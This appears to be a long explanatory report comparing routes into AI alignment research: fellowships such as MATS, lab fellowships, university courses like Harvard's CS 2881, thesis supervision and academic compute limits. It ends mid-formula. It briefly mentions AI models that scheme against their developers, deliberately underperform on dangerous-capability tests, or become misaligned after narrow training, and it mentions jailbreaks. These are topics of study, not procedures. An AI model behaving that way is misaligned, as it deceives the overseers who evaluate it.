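Fellows arrive with a mentor but often haven't settled on a research question. In summer 2026, one MATS stream, on benchmarks for defensive cybersecurity, assigned the direction and let fellows decide how to pursue it. In another, on the mathematics and philosophy of when people can justifiably trust an AI system, the mentor planned to discuss topics with each fellow and settle on one by the second week. A third mentor proposed several projects but was willing to hear fellows' pitches. MATS also has to choose the mentors, and its staff are not experts in every subject. In an earlier round, it had 12 outside advisers review mentors' applications.

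Fellows traditionally write a research plan partway through. MATS warns applicants that they may spend the early weeks rethinking their first idea and learning what good progress looks like on an open-ended problem. Anyone who wants a set curriculum or problems with well-defined answers probably won't enjoy the programme.

Mentors meet their fellows for at least an hour a week and answer messages in between. At the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that tries to explain mathematically how neural networks behave, two or three hours a week is not unusual. Even one hour a week is more than Gleave's minimum, but a 12-week programme has only 12 weekly meetings, compared with about 250 in a PhD.

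Fellows also have a research manager, who meets most of them weekly. The manager helps them plan, helps restart stalled projects, and advises on papers, grants and careers. MATS introduced a version of this role in the winter of 2022–23, partly because fellows will not take every problem to the person who evaluates them. A PhD student having trouble with a supervisor may have nobody comparable to talk to.

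Fellows receive $15,000 for the 12-week main programme, along with housing, meals, travel and a compute allowance. The programme ends with a poster at a symposium for people in the field, but many fellows don't have a finished paper by then. Fellows in a 2024 extension told MATS that when their ten-week main programme ended, they had only just begun to build momentum and were far from publishable results. By the end of the four-month extension, about 75% had released a paper, blog post or codebase, though this figure comes from follow-up with only 18 of 36 fellows.

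The extension now lasts six to 12 months, with a stipend, compute and continued mentoring. About three-quarters of fellows go on to it. MATS accepts fellows based on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their plan and poster. Fellows now spend around 60% of their time at MATS in the extension, so calling the programme three months long is slightly misleading. Sara Price, a former fellow who leads alignment training at Anthropic, called the extension "actually the most valuable part of MATS" because it left more time to explore independently.

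### What the other programmes offer

SPAR, the unpaid online programme, offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, a record at the time. Its mentors can be fairly junior, since SPAR looks for about as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow has. It asks them for two to ten hours a week. SPAR recruits mentors by promising help with their research agendas, so the mentor usually chooses the research question. The round ends with a Demo Day, where participants can show their work to safety organisations.

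AI Safety Camp is another online, unpaid option. People apply to join a project team, and *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists the latest application window as 13 to 29 November.

LASR Labs puts people in teams of three or four in London, with a supervisor and the goal of submitting a paper within 13 weeks. Team members share the credit and the work, which probably makes a finished paper more likely in so short a time. But they have less control over the subject, and LASR matches them to projects only after they arrive, using their stated preferences. One applicant, yeedrag, who applied to seven programmes and wrote up each process, disliked having to accept a place at LASR before knowing whether it would have an interesting project.

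ARENA is a bootcamp in London whose participants do not answer a research question of their own. It lasts four or five weeks, with an optional first week on the basics of neural networks, and pays for travel, accommodation and meals. ARENA reports that the round that ended in June 2026 had 26 participants in person, and that alumni of earlier rounds went on to MATS and LASR.

| Programme | Length and format | Pay | Supervision | Who chooses the question |
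|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS (summer 2026) | 12 weeks, full-time, mostly in person | $15,000, plus housing and meals | Mentor for at least an hour a week, plus a research manager | Depends on the stream |
| SPAR (spring 2026) | 3 months, part-time, remote | None | Mentor | Mentor proposes, applicants choose where to apply |
| LASR Labs (winter 2027) | 13 weeks, full-time, London | £15,000, plus food and flights | One supervisor for a team | Participants state preferences, LASR matches them |
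| ARENA | 4–5 weeks, London | Costs covered | Taught course | No research question |
| Anthropic | 4 months, full-time | $3,850 a week in mid-2026 | Anthropic researcher | Mentor proposes, fellow chooses and shapes |
| OpenAI (2026–27) | Just under 5 months | Monthly stipend | OpenAI researcher | Company sets priority areas |

### When a frontier lab is the host

Anthropic's fellows earn about three times the MATS stipend, although MATS also pays for housing. They spend four months working with people who might hire them. Because the lab runs the fellowship, the colleagues who can vouch for a fellow already work there. More than a third of past fellows have joined the company.

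A lab can also suggest better questions, since its researchers see problems as they come up. But the company then decides which questions are worth asking. Anthropic's fellows work on projects that fit its research priorities. OpenAI's priorities include robustness, oversight of AI agents and serious misuse, but also privacy and ethics, so an OpenAI safety fellow isn't necessarily doing alignment research. Anthropic's programme began in late 2024 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, all working on safety, but it has since broadened. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) lists five areas: safety, security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Someone in the machine-learning systems group could easily spend the four months making models more capable.

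Fellows also get less inside access than they might expect. Anthropic told applicants for early 2026 that they would mainly use external tools, such as open-weight models and public APIs. OpenAI also does not give fellows access to its internal systems. These limits rule out some questions about how the companies train their models, but they make the work easier for outsiders to replicate.

The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* raises the more political objection that outside fellows on five-month placements can't replace permanent staff who take part in the company's decisions. OpenAI announced the programme in April 2026, two months after disbanding its Mission Alignment team, and had dissolved two other safety teams in 2024. The criticism is fair if OpenAI meant the fellowship as a substitute, but it matters less to a student who wants a mentor and a publishable result.

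Students can get some of the same benefits without joining a lab's own programme. Anthropic hosts a stream inside MATS that begins with a session where researchers pitch projects. According to MATS's *Anthropic*, fellows then have about a week to try projects out before stating their preferences, and whoever pitched a project becomes its main mentor. In summer 2026, researchers from OpenAI and Redwood Research pitched too, so fellows could compare the interests of several organisations at the same session.

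### Whether three months can teach judgement

If Gleave is right that people learn to judge ideas by trying them out over years, a short programme will mostly teach fellows to carry out somebody else's idea. Some mentors more or less say this. Arthur Conmy, who ran an interpretability stream in summer 2026, wrote that he found it somewhat easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work fast from scratch. Anthropic wants people in its stream who can "run a lot of experiments quickly". This is a sensible way to use a mentor's one hour a week, but the mentor then makes many of the decisions a future research lead would need to practise.

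LASR Labs has tried to address this by having participants spend the first week comparing and criticising possible projects. It tells them that two equally well-run projects can differ enormously in how much they matter, and concedes that learning to judge this often takes many years. Spending a week choosing between other people's questions is useful, but it gives participants little practice at coming up with their own.

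The MATS extension is a stronger reply, since fellows are expected to work with a high degree of autonomy. MATS has also added a residency for people with their own long-term agendas, which lasts six to 24 months and pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year, according to Larkin. It plans to take up to 30 residents a year. Someone who did the main programme, a full extension and a full residency would spend a little over three years at MATS. That is about as long as a short German PhD, but they would be paid much more and would probably spend more of the time on safety. However, this reply largely accepts Gleave's point about how long it takes to train a research lead.

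People who want to be research contributors have less reason to worry, because three months gives them a lot of practice at the work they will do.

### Who counts as an outsider

Another objection is that the programmes succeed because they admit people universities have already trained. MATS says its ideal technical applicant has research experience, generally at postgraduate level, and research skills make up half of the selection score. In the four rounds before summer 2026, between 20% and 28% of applicants had a doctorate and about another third had a master's degree, according to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* The shares may well be higher among fellows, since selection rewards research experience.

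The programmes reply that they take people other routes would miss. MATS says it looks for talent that "traditional pipelines might overlook" and accepts technical researchers with no background in machine learning. LASR's participants have included undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and chemists and physicists with PhDs who had never worked directly on AI safety. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, a former MATS fellow, says he had no academic background.

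*My MATS 11.0 application experience* illustrates what "outsider" tends to mean. Its author won a place in OpenAI's stream for autumn 2026 with no machine-learning experience on their CV, but they had just finished a degree in mathematics and computer science, had written three papers as first or joint first author, and were an intern at a large software company. They gave up a place on a machine-learning master's course at Carnegie Mellon to take part.

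A short programme can quickly turn a capable researcher from another subject into an alignment researcher, and it can let someone skip a master's degree. There is much less reason to think it could turn someone with no research experience into a researcher, because few such people get in. Most fellowships therefore depend on universities for the first part of the training. This makes them a weaker alternative to universities, but no less useful to a physicist who wants to change field.

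### The hours applicants spend

MATS tells people that the first application form takes one to two hours. Those who get further spend far more. The author who won the OpenAI place put in 35 to 40 hours:

- about two on the first form
- four on tests
- 20 to 25 on written answers for individual streams
- ten preparing for a 25-minute interview

They applied to nine streams, wrote about 4,500 words and got a favourable reply from one. They scored only 435 out of 600 on a coding test but were still accepted. In hindsight, they recommend applying to three to five streams, which they think would cut the total time to about 24 hours.

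yeedrag spent 22 hours on MATS and did not get an offer. Four other applications were cheaper: 17.5 hours for Astra, a five-month fellowship in Berkeley, nine for SPAR, four for LASR and three and a half for ERA, a ten-week programme in Cambridge. Astra accepts MATS's coding score and references, which saved two hours. Altogether, yeedrag spent about 54 hours on these five programmes and got three offers, after turning down LASR's final interview.

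Some of the time spent on applications is useful. Most of the written questions ask for a research idea, and the OpenAI fellow spent much of the time working out proposals, which is close to what a researcher does. yeedrag liked ERA's process best, which took the least time of the five and included an hour of difficult questions about the field. It seems programmes could learn a lot about an applicant without asking for 20 hours of writing.

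Applying widely doesn't always help. MATS advises applicants that applying to extra streams does little to improve their chances. In autumn 2025, SPAR accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects and 20% of those who applied to three to five, but this may be because keener and better-prepared people apply to more.

Nobody seems to have added up the hours that all applicants spend, so this is a rough estimate. If the 804 people in the last stage of MATS's summer 2026 round each spent 15 hours on it, the total was about 12,000 hours, or nearly 100 for every offer. Both of these applicants spent more than 15 hours after the first form. By comparison, a fellow works about 480 hours in the main programme. People with full-time jobs or caring duties have the least time to apply, and they are often the outsiders the programmes hope to reach.

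## The case for university courses and thesis projects

Much of the appeal of teaching alignment within ordinary degrees is that it needs fewer staff per student than a fellowship does. In autumn 2025, one professor and four teaching assistants taught AI safety to about 70 students at Harvard, while MATS had 100 mentors for the 120 fellows in its summer 2026 round. The fellows each got far more attention, but universities already have students and lecturers, and already require many students to write a thesis.

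A student who has to take an advanced course anyway gives up very little by taking one on alignment. She doesn't need to leave a job, move to Berkeley or spend 20 hours on written answers for an application. Fellowships mostly attract people who have already decided they want to work on AI safety, while a course can also attract someone who is curious or needs one more computer science class to graduate.

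Universities could also check other people's published research. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, head teaching assistant Roy Rinberg argues that many papers in the field read like "we tried a thing and it worked". He thinks academics could investigate when such results fail to hold and how specific the claims are. Lecturers have to set exercises anyway, so this checking fits well into a course.

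### Harvard's CS 2881

Boaz Barak, who taught the course, divides his time between Harvard and OpenAI's alignment team. In his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), he told Harvard and MIT students that he would cap the class, partly to keep discussion possible and partly because compute was limited. About 274 people filled in an interest form. Applicants had to complete "homework zero" by 4 August, a month before the first lecture. For this assignment, they had to reproduce a version of emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on narrow bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely.

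Staff on Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) chose students based on their homework, interest and background. About half of those admitted were experienced undergraduates. The rest were graduate students, perhaps a fifth of them doing PhDs. The syllabus required students to be comfortable with proofs, probability and information theory, and able to train a basic neural network. The course was less open than the general case for university teaching suggests, because there were about four interested people for every place and the entry assignment favoured those who could already do a small experiment.

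The class met on Thursdays for nearly three hours. Topics ranged from jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) to the economy and military uses of AI. Students read papers in advance on a platform where they could comment and reply to each other, and Barak used the comments to see what confused them.

In most weeks, about four volunteers also ran a small experiment and presented it in 15 minutes. For the second lecture, the syllabus proposed taking the names of 10,000 well-known people and training a system to find which ones gave the best test scores when inserted into the prompt "You are X". Barak had worried that the groups would have too little time to do anything, but in late September, after four of the 13 lectures, *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (Barak, 2025) reported that the experiments were going well. It added that even the failures were useful because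 researchers usually hear only about finished work. The presentations earned no credit, which Rinberg would change.

The midterm assignment was to recreate one of five papers and add a small twist. A group might try different prompts, or see whether the result held on another model or dataset. Students then had two options for the final project:

- They could extend the midterm format, by recreating a known result with some modifications. One group did this for research on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.
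- They could start something more open-ended. For these projects, the staff looked for a good literature review, a sensible way to evaluate the results and an explanation of how the work could eventually matter. Two groups tried to identify an unknown model from its answers to as few questions as possible.

Each group wrote a five- to ten-page paper in the style of a machine-learning conference and presented a poster. Most groups had two to four members. Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) lists the projects, about 23 in all, with abstracts. One group of four investigated the mechanisms behind subliminal learning, which Anthropic's fellows had demonstrated using a model's preference for owls. This is the sort of follow-up Rinberg has in mind, since the students tried to explain a surprising result that others had found.

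Students had only about a month for their final projects, which began in early November, with papers due on 3 December. About two weeks in, every group had to meet a teaching assistant and write a one-page proposal. The whole class could see the proposals, but few students seem to have read anyone else's. Rinberg thinks the proposals were useful mainly because they made people write something down.

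Marking original research is hard, so Rinberg wanted tasks that are difficult to do but easy to verify. Recreating a paper's main figure fits fairly well, because staff can compare the student's figure with the original. The twist was meant to make students do more than run a coding agent on the paper's code. Barak encouraged them to use AI for everything and expected more ambitious work in return.

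Rinberg said this was a decent arrangement for now but that AI tools might make it too easy. They may well have done so already, since models can now complete much longer tasks alone than they could then. Staff could still mark a student's choice of twist and interpretation of the result, but that takes more expertise than comparing two figures.

### How much work it took

Rinberg stresses that he spent a lot of time on the course, though he gives no total, and that it depended on staff willing to do so. Most groups came to him because he was the assistant most interested in AI safety. One half-hour meeting with each of 23 groups would take eleven and a half hours, so he kept strictly to time. He also gathered a list of project ideas from other researchers, but only about five groups used one. He isn't sure the list was worth the effort, though he would probably make it again.

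One student complained that a single "great, hardworking" assistant had devised the assignments while the professor and the other assistants were "rather tuned-out". This is only one view, but it fits Rinberg's account of who met the groups. A university that wants to copy the course may need one very committed PhD student more than it needs five staff.

He also doubts that the course would have gone as well if it had been only for undergraduates. The instructions were often vague, and the staff relied on students who wanted to learn and didn't worry much about grades. Later versions should be easier to run because the materials now exist and the lectures are on YouTube. Barak has been posting students' notes from this autumn's lectures (Barak, 2026). A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has offered to help other universities with the administrative costs of a similar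 seminar.

### What the students thought

Students rated the course in two anonymous surveys. In the official one (Harvard, 2025), 44 of 65 students responded and 35 gave the course an overall rating. Their average was 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. Twenty-three rated it excellent and one rated it fair. Rinberg also ran his own survey, which 21 of 69 students answered, and used ChatGPT to summarise the responses.

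Students liked the guest speakers most, along with the readings and the projects. Their most common complaint was poor organisation. They learned about the final project too late, sometimes received the marking criteria after the assignment, and had to follow the course across Slack, a reading platform, Google Forms and a separate website. Several wanted more technical lectures or problem sets.

Students gave the feedback on their work 3.59, the lowest score in the official survey and slightly below the department's average. Nine of the 32 who answered that question rated the feedback fair or unsatisfactory. This is a weakness in a course meant to train researchers, because Gleave's whole case for long training depends on frequent judgements from someone experienced.

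The sharpest criticism came from a student who said the course took industry research on safety "as gospel" and left too little time to dispute it. The same student argued that recording almost every class for YouTube kept anything controversial from coming up. Others wanted more opportunities to challenge the speakers. If universities are supposed to provide outside scrutiny, these criticisms matter more than the confusion over deadlines.

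The surveys are encouraging but weak evidence about training. In one survey, 23 of 30 students gave the course the highest mark for pointing them to a potential dissertation topic or research lab. Respondents to Rinberg's form, especially those early in their studies, often said they had become more interested in safety research. But two-thirds of the class didn't answer that form, and students who enjoyed the course were probably more likely to respond. Many people may also have answered both surveys, so the results may not be independent. Neither survey tested students' skills before and after the course or tracked their later jobs.

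It is also hard to tell how many of the course's students would otherwise have stayed away from alignment. In a post with Siwek and Wang on why they enrolled, Jay Chooi mentions already helping to run Harvard's AI safety student group. Chooi worked on the subliminal learning project, so at least one of its four members was committed to the field before the course.

In the official survey, 14 students said the course met a requirement of their degree. One respondent, who was not especially worried about AI, said the course hadn't redirected their research but had been a very good introduction. A fellowship would probably never have reached this person. Whether reaching such people helps the field depends on what they do later, perhaps as reviewers or supervisors.

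### An instructor who works at OpenAI

Barak told students in the syllabus about his job at OpenAI and invited anyone with concerns to contact him, the other staff or the university. In late September, he admitted that he found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI and knew its methods best. He said he wasn't yet sure how well he was handling the conflict of interest.

A commenter on Rinberg's article feared that courses like this one would dismiss concerns such as the danger of recursive self-improvement and concentrate on short-term harms that could embarrass AI companies. OpenAI has written that it wants to develop AI capable of recursive self-improvement, which the commenter considers extremely dangerous.

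Another commenter replied that closeness to OpenAI isn't a problem as long as the instructor makes clear how controversial it is to work for a leading AI company. They somewhat trusted Barak to do so, and were more concerned that people with stronger worries about AI rarely get the chance to teach such a course, because computer science departments tend not to hire them.

The syllabus is a partial answer to the first commenter. One October session was devoted to recursive self-improvement, with readings on how quickly an intelligence explosion could happen, and another covered models that scheme against their developers. But students can study how fast self-improvement might happen without asking whether any company should attempt it, and the reading list doesn't show which of these questions they discussed.

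The list of speakers supports the student's complaint about industry more than the objection about OpenAI in particular. Of the ten guests named in the syllabus, four worked at OpenAI, three at Anthropic, and one each at Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. OpenAI's chief economist gave the economics lecture. In 2026, Barak instead invited two academic economists, Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones, which seems a clear improvement on this point.

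Barak's second job, at OpenAI, also has advantages. Students heard from people who work on the systems they were studying, and some of the students' ideas may have reached OpenAI. After the class practised writing rules for how a model should behave, Barak said the discussion might influence his thinking about OpenAI's own rules.

### What other courses make students do

Most of the courses below end with a project, but they differ in how they get students to practise judging research.

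| Course | Final project | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard, autumn 2025 | Paper of 5–10 pages and a poster | Recreation of a published result, with a twist |
| Princeton, spring 2025 | Proposal, talk and paper (50% of the grade) | Two debates (35%), participation (15%) |
| UMass Amherst, spring 2026 | About half a conference paper (40%) | Reading critiques, programming and quizzes (20% each) |
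| Toronto, winter 2024 | Project | Two written homeworks, a paper presentation |
| Seven-week course in Japan, 2024 | Group talk and short report (50%) | Group presentation (30%), attendance (20%) |

In Princeton University's *COS 598A* (2025), a presenter summarises a paper, two critics attack it and two proponents defend it. Critics who find the experiments unconvincing must say which experiment is missing. Everyone else scores the paper before and after the debate on a scale like the one conference reviewers use. The course project begins with a three- or four-page grant proposal in which the team explains why the problem matters and what hypothesis it will test. This gives students some practice at choosing a question, which many short fellowships leave to the mentor.

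UMass' *CS 690S* (2026) is closer to a traditional course. Before each class, students write a critique of every assigned paper, including one weakness and an idea for follow-up work. They also program several standard methods that use people's behaviour or preferences to learn what they want. The final project must contain something new and report experimental results, but it can build on research students are already doing for their degree. Because students may use AI for everything else, the instructor added short in-class quizzes, which should be easy for anyone who did the work without relying too heavily on AI.

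The University of Toronto's 2024 course combined written homework with a presentation and a project. The homework makes sense for a partly mathematical subject, since a student can present a paper well without being able to derive its results.

The Japanese course involved no programming. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes seven weekly sessions of three and a half hours at a private science and engineering university. The 35 students worked in seven groups. Each group picked a risk, worked out who could be harmed and how to test for it, and proposed ways to reduce it. The final report only had to be longer than two pages.

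Nineteen students answered the survey at the end of the course. Sixteen said they had at least somewhat achieved its aims for reasoning about ethics and safety, and two said they had not achieved them at all. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied students may have been more likely to respond and that they did not test students before and after the course. Several students wanted code or at least a demonstration. One group later turned its project into an ICLR workshop paper, which is impressive for a course without programming but is little evidence of how the other six groups did.

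A student who liked the subject after taking the Japanese course would still have to learn to run experiments, whereas a student from the Harvard or UMass course would leave with code and a draft paper to show a fellowship mentor. However, the Japanese format is much easier to copy because it needs neither compute nor staff who can debug 23 projects. It could suit a university that wants to introduce many students to the subject.

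Even the more technical courses are short. Respondents at Harvard averaged five and a half hours of work a week outside class. With lectures, that comes to about 110 hours over the term, less than a quarter of the time a fellow spends in the main MATS programme. Barak called his course a "tasting menu", and many of its topics could fill a course of their own.

### From a few early courses to about a dozen

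A few university courses on AI alignment existed before 2022, when 80,000 Hours told readers that there were probably none. Columbia's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy* (2018) covered how to keep AI within safety, ethical and legal limits, as well as its economic and political effects. A commenter on *EA syllabi and teaching materials*, a list of courses, mentions a Berkeley course on the safety of artificial general intelligence in autumn 2018. Philosophers also taught the subject. *Artificial Intelligence and the Value-Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2021) outlines a two-month seminar at Toronto.

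Most regular alignment courses for computer scientists began in 2023 or later. The University of Utah's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment* ran in autumn 2023, with three programming assignments and a research project. Toronto's computer science course began in January 2024. Its lecturer believed that it was only the fifth regular alignment course at a major university, and that three of the other four were less than six months old.

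There are now considerably more such courses. Stanford (2025) has an introductory course with quizzes and a project, and UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025) includes practical homework on training models. In Germany, the University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (2026) gave master's students weekly lectures and exercises this summer. Tan and colleagues also list Carnegie Mellon and a student-led course at Berkeley. They found that most comparable courses in Japan were about ethics and AI literacy and offered much less practice at testing systems.

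Harvard, Princeton and UMass bring the total to about a dozen universities with such courses, but nobody seems to keep a full count. A proper search would surely find more, though some of these courses cover safety or trustworthy AI in general and wouldn't belong in a strict count of alignment courses.

University courses dedicated to alignment are probably still unusual. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026) counts 73 AI majors, 89 minors and 118 concentrations at American universities, but these cover AI in general. It also cites a 2024 master's thesis that sampled 80 research-intensive American universities and found that the most common number of AI courses was three. A department with only three AI courses is unlikely to devote one to alignment. Its students may find it easier to work on alignment through a thesis, which needs a willing supervisor but no new course.

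### How a student sets up an alignment thesis

In the simplest case, the supervisor proposes the topic. Heriot-Watt University, for example, has listed a master's project on the safety of language models. The project is rated as highly difficult, is open to one student and requires full ethical approval. Approval can take weeks, so students should check early whether a project needs it. Some research centres actively recruit students. NorwAI's *Available master thesis assignments* advertises a spring event in Norway where researchers pitch topics to students who will start in the autumn.

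Students can also write a proposal for their own thesis idea at AAIL, a research lab where PhD students supervise master's theses. They can instead do the thesis as a company internship if they already have the internship and a supervisor at the company. The lab takes about six master's students a year, so a good proposal doesn't guarantee a place.

Outside researchers sometimes publish topics as well. In *AI Safety Research Project Ideas*, Evans and Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered to work with students and others for two to six months on questions they had chosen. A student who wants to use such a topic for a thesis still needs someone in the department to accept it.

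A student's local supervisor may know a lot about machine learning and very little about alignment. Suppose the student wants to find out whether a model deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous abilities. The supervisor can still tell her whether the comparison is fair, whether she has tried enough different prompts, whether she can finish by June, and whether her conclusion goes further than her data.

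A supervisor may not know that someone has already answered a student's question on a forum, since much of the field's work appears outside journals. The supervisor may also not know whether a model the student has trained to fail on purpose resembles one that might fail on its own. The student should therefore discuss the idea with a safety researcher, as Gleave advises PhD students to do. A master's student has less time to recover from a bad choice, so she should do this before she registers the topic.

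One such conversation may be enough for a replication. For a more original project, it helps to have a co-supervisor who follows the work throughout. Several organisations arrange this:

- Effective Thesis has students apply for a project it has already vetted, then develop it into a thesis with an expert or organisation. The fellowship lasts three months and takes up to ten hours a week.
- AISIG, a student initiative in Groningen, matches students with experienced researchers and can help with compute.
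- AI Safety Amsterdam's *Research Hub* finds supervisors for students who have an idea, and students for researchers who have a project.

The University of Amsterdam (2025) runs a more formal version for AI in general. Its honours students write their master's theses with guidance from researchers elsewhere in the ELLIS network. Eleven graduated in October 2025, and several projects from the programme have appeared at leading conferences.

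The local supervisor normally remains responsible for the degree. The outside mentor can suggest a better question or warn that an experiment is unrealistic, but usually has no say in the grade. This can be awkward for the student, because the mentor may want a quick result and usable code while the university wants a review of earlier work and a full account of the method. It is sensible for both supervisors to agree on a one-page plan at the start, including who decides if they disagree and whether the student may publish.

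### What examiners reward, and how long students have

Examiners judge an alignment thesis by much the same criteria as any other. At KTH in Stockholm, these are novelty, soundness and clarity, and don't include whether the work will make AI safer. A student can therefore get a good grade for a careful answer to a question that hardly matters, or a poor one after choosing an important question that proved too hard.

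This gives students a reason to be cautious, but their work can still be useful. A sound test that fails to confirm a famous result can make a good thesis, because the examiner judges how the student did the work. Recreating a result and then extending it, as in Barak's course, is also fairly safe, because the student has something to hand in even if the extension fails.

How much a student can attempt depends mainly on the degree. In Europe, a bachelor's thesis is commonly worth around 12 to 15 credits and a master's thesis 30, with each credit representing 25 to 30 hours of work. A bachelor's student therefore has roughly 300 to 450 hours and a master's student 750 to 900, though many British master's projects are shorter. A full-length master's thesis nominally takes more time than the 480 hours of the main MATS programme, but the student may see a supervisor less often and has no research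 manager to help when the project stalls.

Bachelor's students usually have other classes and may be doing research for the first time, so a narrow question with existing code suits them best. Master's students can often work on the thesis full-time for several months, and should have time to change direction once. Doctoral students have years, so they can drop a question that leads nowhere. They also play a much larger part in choosing their questions, and their examiners expect an original contribution to knowledge, often several connected papers.

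Good undergraduate and master's work can reach readers outside the university. The Oxford Witt Lab, which takes undergraduates, master's students and doctoral students for projects on AI capability, safety and security, reports papers at leading conferences and a prize for the best master's thesis. These results may not be typical, because the lab promises regular, close supervision that many departments can't offer every student, and because, like any lab, it advertises its successes.

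### Does matching students with topics work?

The most detailed record comes from Effective Thesis, which reviewed its own services for the year to June 2022. These services covered many subjects, from animal welfare to AI, so the results are only a rough guide to alignment. Effective Thesis surveyed 549 people, and 97 (about 18%) replied.

Respondents said that coaching mainly gave them useful contacts and career advice. It helped them less with choosing a research topic, which surprised the organisation because that was one of the coaching's main purposes. The organisation's database of supervisors was less useful to them. Of the 25 respondents who had used it, two found someone, and only one of those was a thesis supervisor, for a PhD. Organisers of research fellowships found the database more useful, and it gave them 5% to 30% of the mentors they needed.

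Effective Thesis also tried to count the people whose research careers it had changed most. It knew of nine recent cases with short-term effects. It multiplied these by five, because only about a fifth of the engaged users had replied, and by three, because only a third had reached their thesis deadline:

9 × 5 × 3 = 135.

About 53% of earlier cases showed effects a year or more later, so the organisation estimated 71 lasting cases. The multiplication by five assumes that people who ignored the survey had benefited as often as those who answered it. That is unlikely, and the organisation conceded its estimate was probably still inflated. The assumption also makes the service look cheap. Spending of $160,000 comes to about $1,200 for each of 135 cases, but nearly $18,000 for each of the nine the organisation knew about. The true cost per case is probably in between.

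About 60% of Effective Thesis' users were already considerably engaged with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long promoted work on AI safety. Effective Thesis had hoped to attract more newcomers. It has grown since then, and its *Our mission* reports more than 2,000 students supported and 500 coached, but these figures don't measure how many theses changed.

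Students are probably more likely to come across alignment by chance on their department's list of topics than through an organisation they have to look for. One of Effective Thesis's success stories suggests that a thesis service can also lead students to fellowships. A master's student in mathematical logic and computer science, who was already interested in alignment, came for coaching, applied to a research fellowship at the coach's suggestion and was accepted.

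## How far limited compute restricts university research

A student who has found a supervisor and a good question may still lack the computing power to run the experiments. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that offers researchers free computing, says on its *Compute Cluster* page that large models are so expensive and awkward to run that many people outside industry can't do advanced safety research. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, says that companies and nonprofits increasingly do the work instead, because they have more money than universities and can move faster.

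The usual reply to concerns about limited compute is that much alignment research needs little of it. Theoretical work needs almost none. Testing a model for deception, studying the inside of a small model or retraining it on a few thousand examples needs some, but far less than training a model from scratch. Whether the reply is right depends on what hardware academics have and what they want to do with it.

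### Four GPUs for a few days

The best-known figures come from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed academics in April 2024 about their access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculations in AI. The survey spread for three weeks by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels, and 50 researchers at 35 institutions answered. About 60% of them were PhD students.

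A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or eight to 16 for days. Eighty-five percent had no budget for cloud computing, so they depended on whatever their university owned. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with the computing available to them at three out of five or lower. One reported waiting up to two or three days for a GPU, and another said the waits were much longer before deadlines.

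The survey was small, and people annoyed with their university's computers had more reason to fill it in. The differences between universities may matter more than the typical figure. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four gaming GPUs in a desktop computer, while Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 H100s, then the newest data-centre GPUs.

The survey is more than two years old, but people still rely on it. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research*, an article from November, Allen and Taufer (2026) repeat its figures to describe the compute academics can use. More recent evidence comes from published papers, which show the compute researchers used rather than what they could have used.

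In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight leading conferences had accepted between 2022 and 2024. Among the minority of papers that said how many GPUs they used, the median was four. The researchers also surveyed 229 first authors and could compare 140 of the responses with the published papers. In 46% of those cases, the author had used more GPUs than the paper reported, partly because it left out some experiments. A student who plans a project from the hardware listed in a similar paper may therefore need more GPUs than it lists.

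*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,921 papers from three language technology conferences, up to 2025. Among the papers that reported enough about their hardware to measure it, the median set-up became about 14 times as powerful in five years, mostly because researchers bought newer chips. By 2025 its peak speed was 1,248 trillion calculations a second, equal to four A100s, an older data-centre GPU that many respondents to the 2024 survey already had. The typical academic in that survey therefore had roughly the same hardware as was used for a typical conference paper in 2025, including papers from industry.

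Students on taught courses often have less access to compute than PhD students. In *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025), which reports on discussions among educators, one expert complained that students wanted to do interesting things but "we just don't have the GPU access". Even where a university had a large computing centre, students had to compete with researchers, its main users. Many lecturers used Google's Colab service instead, which the experts thought too weak for advanced projects.

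### What fits on one card

For fine-tuning, the first obstacle is usually memory. Suppose a student wants to retrain an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. In full fine-tuning, she lets all of them change. She uses Adam, a standard method for deciding how far to move each parameter at each step, and a common set-up in which the computer stores some numbers in 16 bits (two bytes) and others in 32 bits (four bytes). For every parameter, it has to hold:

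| Item | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The parameter itself, in 16 bits | 2 |
| Its gradient, which shows how changing the parameter would affect the error | 2 |
| A more precise copy of the parameter, in 32 bits | 4 |
| Adam's running average of recent gradients | 4 |
| Adam's running average of their squares | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

Training a model with eight billion parameters, at 16 bytes each, takes 128 GB of memory. It also takes memory for activations, the intermediate results the computer keeps while processing each batch of text, which grow with the length and number of the texts. An A100 has up to 80 GB, so a student needs at least two, and a 24 GB gaming card is far too small.

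She can get round this by storing the model in four bits per parameter, or half a byte, which brings it down to about 4 GB. Rounding the parameters like this is called quantisation. She then freezes them and trains only some small additions called adapters. If W is one of the model's large tables of parameters, the adapted version is

W + BA,

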